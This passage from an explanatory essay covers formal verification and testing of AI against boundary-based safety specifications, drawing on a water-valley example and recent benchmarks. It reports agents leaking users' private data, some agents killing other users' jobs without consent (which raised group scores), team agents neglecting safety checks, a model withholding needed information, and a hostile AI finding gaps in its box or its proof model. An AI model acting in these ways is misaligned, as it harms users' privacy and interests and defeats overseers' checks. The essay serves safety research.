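| Everyone stays within their allotment in a very dry month | Every person and organisation | The wetland | The flow at its inlet |
| The governor renews an emergency order over the gates every month | The province's procedure | The residents, who have a 14-day limit | Approval by the council and the court |

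Each level needs its own pass mark. If one of the valley's 170 households runs out of water, 99.4 per cent still have it, so an average would still look excellent.

The testers also need many runs. An AI that leaves a household without water in 1 per cent of dry summers has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 simulated dry summers without a failure, but only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300. So 300 runs without a failure are decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, at least in summers like the simulated ones.

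### What a proof needs

A proof can cover every course of events in a model, including those that no tester thought to simulate. It needs the three parts that Ammann's programme is building tools for. In the valley, the world model would describe how rain, leaks, gates and people affect the flow of water. The specification might require that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, every household on a list L gets half a unit this season:

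$$P\big(w_h \ge 0.5 \text{ for every household } h \text{ in } L\big) \ge 0.99$$

The third part is a proof certificate, which a small, separate program can check line by line, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

If the list omits Mara's household, this statement can be true and its proof correct even though her taps are dry. Errors in the entries can also go undetected. If the cooperative's entry counts the chair's word as consent, the verifier will approve a release that the board never saw. If the wetland's entry covers the river but not the groundwater, an approved plan can still drain the wetland from below.

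Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the model and the list are right, but there is a 2 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrong. The overall chance of harm could be as high as about 2 per cent. Tightening the proof's limit to one in a billion would barely change that figure.

The writers can look for such errors by giving the verifier at least one known bad plan for each entry. If the verifier accepts a plan that dries out Mara's tap, something is missing. Software engineers similarly plant bugs to see whether their tests catch them. This method finds only omissions that somebody has thought of.

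### How far verification has come

Engineers have verified real systems, but mostly small pieces of software with a clear purpose. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Because seL4 keeps programs out of each other's memory, this was partly a proof about boundaries. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. The proof assumes that the processor works as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read protected memory. The proof couldn't rule this out because its model of the processor didn't include this kind of leak.

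Verifying AI systems themselves is harder. In 2017, researchers proved some safety properties of neural networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, but each network had only 300 neurons. A verifier for the valley could avoid this problem by checking each plan instead of the network that produced it.

ARIA originally hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA (2025) widened the work from physical control systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents whose actions people can audit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still treats how to formally model more kinds of systems as an open question. In 2026, Ammann's programme invited teams to build production-grade security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". It expects AI to do much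 of the proving.

Nobody seems to have verified a deployed AI against a list of people's and groups' boundaries. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the list will be the most likely place for mistakes.

### Keeping information where it belongs

Researchers have already tested extensively whether AI agents respect privacy boundaries. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, Mara's doctor is allowed to know about her illness, but her employer is not. Whether sharing is a violation depends on who sends what to whom, about whom and on what terms. An entry for an allowed channel covers similar details.

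*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models about 147 facts on each of ten invented people and had the models write to recipients such as landlords and doctors. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested messages within a firm and to outsiders. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants shared by a whole household, office, school or clinic. Two other benchmarks, *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) and *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave agents access to a user's messages, calendar and other applications.

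| Benchmark | What the percentage measures | Selected scores (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025 | Private facts that the model revealed in the wrong setting at least once in five tries | GPT-4o 14.8%, GPT-5 25.1%, Claude 4 Sonnet 44.4%, Qwen-3 32B 69.1% |
| Fu and colleagues, April 2026 | Cases with any leak | DeepSeek-R1 15.8%, GPT-5 27.8%, Grok-3 50.9% |
| *GateMem*, June 2026 | Access checks that the assistant failed | GPT-5.4 with the full history: household 16.8%, office 33.9% |
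| Goel and Gurevych, June 2026 | Scenarios with any leak | Claude Opus 4.7 13.7%, average of 15 agents 67.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 98.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, October 2026 | Tasks with any leak in one run | Claude Opus 5 32.5–43.6%, GPT-6 Astra 36.9–45.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.4% |

Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, and Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that cause leaks, so the higher scores in late 2026 don't show that agents are getting worse. The scores are useful for comparing agents on the same test, but not for estimating how often agents leak in ordinary use.

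A model can also score well by being unhelpful. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate in the firm, but it passed on only 53 per cent of the information that recipients needed, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-5. Avoiding leaks and sharing necessary information are compatible to some extent, since Claude Opus 4.7 included everything necessary in 81 per cent of scenarios while leaking in 14 per cent.

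Fu and colleagues found more violations in reports to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and generally less leakage to outsiders than within the firm. GPT-5 violated privacy in 36 per cent of cases involving superiors and 17 per cent of those involving outsiders. In the valley, an AI with this pattern would protect the cooperative's secrets from the town better than it protected a farmer's secrets from the chair, so testing only the outer boundary would overstate how well it protects privacy.

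Guo and colleagues also found that agents protect obviously sensitive data better. On average, they leaked 17 per cent of credit-card details but 77 per cent of booking details and 85 per cent of personal preferences. Mara's meter readings show when the family is away, but they look more like booking details than card details, so an agent may be more likely to leak them.

Some of this seems fixable. Goel and Gurevych tried three simple interventions, and each cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points, excluding runs where the agent refused the task. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a small model's violations on *CIMemories* below 5 per cent after 48 tasks, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained model. However, *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents become more willing to share sensitive information after they see other agents do so, so an AI that passes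 when tested alone may still fail when tested with other agents.

### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, both had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

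No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so even a perfect program that stayed within budget would miss half the cases.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Good behaviour by one agent, or on one task, was therefore a poor predictor of how the team would behave.

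Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Team members were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice missed patients and try to fix the problem. Across the models, adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. This is suggestive, but the AI that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. The explanation was also weaker for the news task.

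Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any agent's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system.

This finding is a problem for a specification based on boundaries, because the agents did harm partly by staying within their assigned tasks. In the valley, one AI might schedule the gates, another bill the farms and a third forecast the rain. Each could keep to its job while Mara's tap runs dry, so one of them needs to be assigned to check the taps.

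Those agents all had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user and shared a scarce resource. Its 77 scenarios covered computing budgets, software releases, clinic appointments and group bookings. In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and the budget couldn't cover them all. The table gives the value of the completed jobs as a share of the highest possible value.

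| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

Other agents did too much. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a test that measured only the group's total would reward agents for violating individual users' boundaries. The valley's testers should count overrides separately from the amount of water delivered.

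Teams of separate agents can do better than a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent.

In the group bookings, agents often placed an order before reading a message about it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 46 per cent. The dam's gate controller could use the same check and read any pending objection before it opens the gate.

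Neither experiment directly tests a collective's boundary, because no group in either one had a board, a vote or any other formal way to consent. They do show that testing one copy of the bargaining AI isn't enough to predict what forty copies will do.

### Harm that crosses no boundary

An AI can pass every test of whether it respects a person's boundary and still ruin that person's life. It could hurt Mara's mother, who lives in another valley, without touching Mara or telling her. It could also destroy the crops Mara depends on, which Dalrymple doesn't count as piercing her boundary.

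One reply under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* suggests extending boundaries to cover property, which would protect people's food. Another reader objects that "my food sources are not my property, they're a farmer's property". If the farmer sells the harvest for fuel and everyone involved in the sale consents, the property rule does not protect the people who would have eaten it.

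Another suggestion, that a person's boundary should extend over everything they care about, could give an AI conflicting boundaries that it cannot protect together. For example, Mara may care about keeping the wetland wet while an orchard owner cares just as much about draining it.

Testers would find the harm to Mara's mother only if they checked the records of everyone a plan affects, including people outside the valley. A failing food supply would show up in stocks and prices months before anyone went hungry, so the clauses on food and water need their own tests, with limits that trigger an early alarm.

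### A cleverer adversary

Cederborg argues that finding and closing such gaps won't protect anyone from a clever AI that already aims to hurt them. He compares it to keeping an AI in a box by patching every hole humans can find, when the AI can find holes that humans can't.

One reply is that a proof, unlike a list of patches, covers every plan in the model, so the AI gains nothing by inventing one that the writers hadn't imagined. But the AI can still look for places where the model is wrong. For example, seL4's model of the hardware left out the processor flaw Meltdown.

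Another approach is to remove whole channels instead of guarding them. Dalrymple suggests that superhuman systems might not be allowed to communicate with people, and that human-level AIs could reject any action that looks like a message. This would not suit the bargaining AI, which needs persuasive speech, though the allocating AI can manage without it. Another commenter would use only simple safeguards that can't easily fail and narrow AIs that keep no memory between jobs. Someone else in the thread objects that this makes only weak AIs safe and doesn't protect against a strong one built by someone else.

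Cederborg limits his argument to an AI that is already hostile. He accepts that boundaries may work well against accidents and weaker systems, so closing known gaps is still worthwhile. But he seems right that no test could give much assurance against a hostile superintelligence.

The testers can at least estimate how many gaps remain. Suppose two independent teams look for ways to harm Mara that comply with every entry. One team finds 20 and the other finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's gaps, so its 20 may be about a third of all the gaps, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams have found 30, so perhaps 30 remain. This assumes that every gap is equally easy to find, but the gaps Cederborg worries about are harder to find. His problem would look like a long run of perfect scores followed by a kind of harm that no test had covered.

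### Many small permitted acts

A commenter in the same thread imagines an AI that adds a small amount of toxic gas to the air. One such AI would do no noticeable harm, but a billion would make the planet uninhabitable.

The valley could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 12 units would reach the wetland this summer and it needs 10. The specification allows errors of up to 0.1 units per pump, and each of the forty farms' pumps takes exactly that much extra. Together they take 4 units, which leaves the wetland with only 8 even though every pump passes its test. A shared limit of 2 units for all the pumps, or 0.05 per pump, would prevent this.

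Information can add up in the same way. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 288 cases in which no single conversation reveals a secret but several together do, so a filter that checks each conversation separately would find nothing to block. One conversation might contain the date of an appointment, another its booking code, and a third the fact that the code belongs to a counselling service. Agents using a small model with various memory systems stated the whole secret in 6 to 14 per cent of cases, during ordinary tasks that didn't need it. The same model did so in 23 per cent of cases when given the full history.

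Identical agents make this kind of harm more likely because they tend to do the same thing at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning led copies of one model to make similar choices, which left the whole group worse off. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), copies of another model saw a record of an earlier success, and in all 24 runs every copy chose the same option. If forty bargaining agents get the same drought forecast, they may all fill their farms' tanks on the same night. The testers should therefore run all forty together with the same forecast, and measure the flow into the wetland as well as the water each pump takes.
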